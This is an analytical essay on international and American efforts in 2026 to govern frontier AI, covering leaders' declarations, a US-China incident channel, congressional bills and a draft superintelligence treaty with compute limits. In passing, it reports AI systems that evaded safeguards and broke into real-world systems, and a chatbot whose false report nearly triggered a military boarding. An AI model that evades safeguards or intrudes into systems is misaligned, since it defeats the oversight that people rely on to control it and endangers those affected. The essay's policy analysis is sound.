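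A near miss involving the American military became public in September. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, recounts a CNN report about the conflict with Iran. A chatbot used by intelligence analysts wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the error and the military called off the operation.

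These incidents were focusing events in Birkland's sense, but they killed nobody and seem to have affected leaders most. In a joint call in September, heads of government cited AI systems that had evaded safeguards and broken into real-world systems. The failure of Herstatt Bank in 1974 also alarmed officials more than voters.

### Campaigns for a ban

Campaigners had tried for years before the incidents to stop the most advanced AI work. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the companies didn't pause. In October 2025 the institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all intellectual tasks. Its early signatories included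 the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Duke of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

The institute also commissioned a poll in which 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built. Quinnipiac found less support for stopping in September 2026, when it offered people a milder choice. In that poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

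After the incidents, the institute's demands became more detailed. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to require licenses to develop and release AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also called for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

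The campaign's influence is hard to separate from that of the incidents, as with the campaign against nuclear tests and the Cuban missile crisis. The campaign had made the idea of losing control of AI familiar to politicians, but heads of government made their joint call only after the break-ins had given them examples.

### Declarations

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway published the joint call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. News reports soon counted 21 or 22 countries. The first list included Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

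The leaders called for mandatory testing of models before release, with independent evaluators, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and make verification possible, a request governments could meet through discussion alone.

The next day at the UN, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The day after that, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, but the briefing created no obligations.

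A smaller group of six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, went further in November. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they promised to develop a common way to evaluate the most advanced models for loss of control as well as misuse, and to publish the results that aren't sensitive. The American and Chinese governments didn't sign, but the declaration might still influence some of the leading developers because American companies signed.

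### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks on 20 September, according to Huxiu. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Because CNN had reported the near miss with the Chinese ship two days before the trade talks, Huxiu suspects that the near miss led to the channel. Neither government has linked the two, and officials had probably planned to discuss AI before the story appeared.

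The channel may be useful, but the two governments have published few details. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November the governments still hadn't announced who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a clear duty to notify might not be enough, since countries have ignored the one adopted after Chernobyl.

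The next exchange was supposed to address some of this. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian expected officials to discuss what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would also need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do about a country that stayed silent. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

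It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but their summit was not the detailed talks that officials had planned.

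The most specific result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first describes an agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then a narrower one about major operations. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Human involvement could mean very little review, since an officer who approves 100 computer-generated targets an hour is involved but has only 36 seconds for each one.

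Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new one covers more, but outsiders can't verify either.

### Autonomous weapons at the UN

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

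This is only a mandate, not yet a treaty, but it is progress because reluctant governments had used the earlier stage to block any drafting.

### American law and the White House accord

On 29 September, a week after rejecting international governance, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Under the voluntary accord, the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

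Three proposals in Congress would go further and give the government legal powers over AI companies. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block dangerous models but would not set binding federal safety standards.
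- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended harm. It would also let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of them is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters will then have to introduce any unfinished bill again.

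| Measure | Legally binding? | Does a text exist? | Have the states that matter joined? | Depth so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September call for control | No | Yes | Not the United States or China | Little |
| US–China dialogue and channel | No | Short announcements only | Yes | Little; procedures unpublished |
| White House accord | No | Yes | The United States, with six companies | Some, if companies hire independent auditors |
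| Paris declaration | No | Yes | Not the United States or China | Some, if signatories publish their test results |
| Understanding on military decisions | No | No published text | Yes | Unknown |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Undecided | No, due in two years | The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules | None |
| Bills in Congress | Only if passed | Drafts | Would apply to the United States | Potentially large |

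The table omits the fourth sense of "achieved", a fall in risk, because it is too early to judge this for any of these measures.

Some binding rules on catastrophic AI risk predate the break-ins of 2026. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and since August 2025 the law has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the largest risks. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators passed both laws without a prior disaster, when few voters ranked AI among their main concerns. The laws didn't prevent the break-ins, but they are good evidence against the strict claim that governments regulate only after a catastrophe.

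### A draft treaty on superintelligence

These measures are much weaker than the agreement some researchers want. Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop dangerous AI development but let people keep using existing, safe systems.

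The draft limits training, the process of building a model by adjusting it on huge amounts of data. Developers could not use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train a model, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. They would have to declare any training that uses between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and accept monitoring. Owners would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip) in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

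The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. In practice 16 H100s can do about 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, so they would need about 18 days to reach the lower training limit and five years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small unregistered group of chips therefore couldn't do much harm quickly. But a hidden cluster of 1,600 could reach the upper limit in 18 days, so inspectors would need to track chips from the factory onwards. Tracking new chips is feasible because very few companies can make the most advanced ones, but chips already sold would be harder to find.

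A fixed limit would also become less effective over time. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that once required 64 times the legal limit would be legal after four years. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

This ban would be the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work on an idea without a large building or much electricity. The draft combines several methods, including interviews, whistleblower protection and intelligence gathering. A government might reasonably doubt that these would uncover a small secret team, especially if existing AI models could do much of the team's work.

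### How a halt would end

Governments would have to agree on what a halt was for before they could decide when to end it. If they wanted time for safety research, they could end it once developers showed they could control a superintelligent system. But developers might have to build one to get some of that evidence. If China's main aim was to stop the United States from dominating the world with AI, China would want a share of control as well as proof of safety.

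The *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes a ban that would be lifted only with both broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable and strong public support. Scientists disagree so much about AI that the need for consensus could keep a ban in place for decades. Supporters might welcome that, but a government that expected large economic gains from AI would probably want a way to end the ban sooner.

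A treaty that is easy to leave is also risky. Suppose it let either country withdraw with six months' notice, as the INF Treaty did, and one of them still had 100,000 H100s. Those chips could do 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a hundred times the draft's upper limit, in about a month. If the country started secretly when it gave notice, it could finish about five months before it had legally left. Inspectors would have to keep control of the chips throughout the notice period, and each country would still worry about what the other might do afterwards.

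These proposals are mostly for governments that already believe the danger is serious. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. Inspections could convince the United States that China had stopped, but they wouldn't give a president who thinks the danger is exaggerated a reason to stop. The proposals leave open whether a disaster, specialists, voters or other countries would change that president's mind.

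### What each view predicts

People who think governments act only after a disaster would expect the United States and China to only make announcements until AI kills people or causes very visible damage. The two countries might then agree quickly, but probably on rules that address only that kind of accident. For example, if the accident began during a test, governments might regulate how companies isolate models during testing and neglect what happens after release. A binding and demanding agreement before any such accident would be strong evidence against this view.

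People who trust experts and officials would look for progress in meetings that few others notice. Testing specialists from the two countries might agree on what counts as a serious incident and how to measure dangerous abilities, and their governments might then adopt those definitions. This could happen even if AI remained a low priority for voters. The main difficulty is that AI specialists disagree about the danger, and many work for the companies concerned.

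On the incentive view, the United States and China will accept measures that require little sacrifice and refuse limits on their own best models. The record so far fits this well. They agreed to share warnings, and both benefit if neither starts a war because of a chatbot's mistake. But in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chip sales to China. The two countries might later agree to keep the most dangerous models away from everyone else, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

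Supporters of starting with soft law can point to the accord and the Paris declaration as the first steps they recommend. They would expect auditors and insurers to turn vague promises into detailed standards, which legislatures could later make compulsory. The accord's minimum standards, due at the end of January 2027, will be an early test. If they only describe what the six companies already do, the accord will have little depth.

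### How AI differs from earlier hazards

Only a few countries can build the most advanced AI, which should make an agreement easier. The two that matter most, the United States and China, are close competitors. Huxiu cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which people comparing answers from the best American and Chinese models preferred the American one only about 55% of the time. This may encourage the two governments to negotiate, since neither can expect to stay far ahead. But Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, and a government that expects to win has less reason to agree to stop competing.

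AI also changes faster than governments usually negotiate. When governments decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, nobody had invented the kind of model that today's chatbots use. The text they have requested is due in late 2028, and if it became a treaty, states would then have to ratify it. An agreement that took that long would need rules that members could update without ratifying them again, as the Montreal Protocol allows for chemicals it already covers.

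The money at stake is also far greater than it was with ozone. The United States estimated that cutting CFCs would cost $21 billion in total, in 1985 dollars, while Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. AI companies also have no obvious substitute for a more capable model, whereas DuPont could expect to sell one for CFCs. Companies can still profit from current models and narrower systems, so a limit on the most advanced models wouldn't destroy the industry, but investors would lose some of the gains they are paying for.

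Governments also disagree more about how likely an AI catastrophe is than they did about ozone once the evidence was available. Suppose a halt would cost a country $300 billion a year, and an AI catastrophe would cost it $30 trillion. The halt would be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 1 percentage point. A government that expects a reduction of 3 points would expect to avoid $900 billion in losses a year, so it should sign. One that expects a reduction of 0.1 points would expect to avoid only $30 billion, so it should refuse even if it fully trusted the inspectors.
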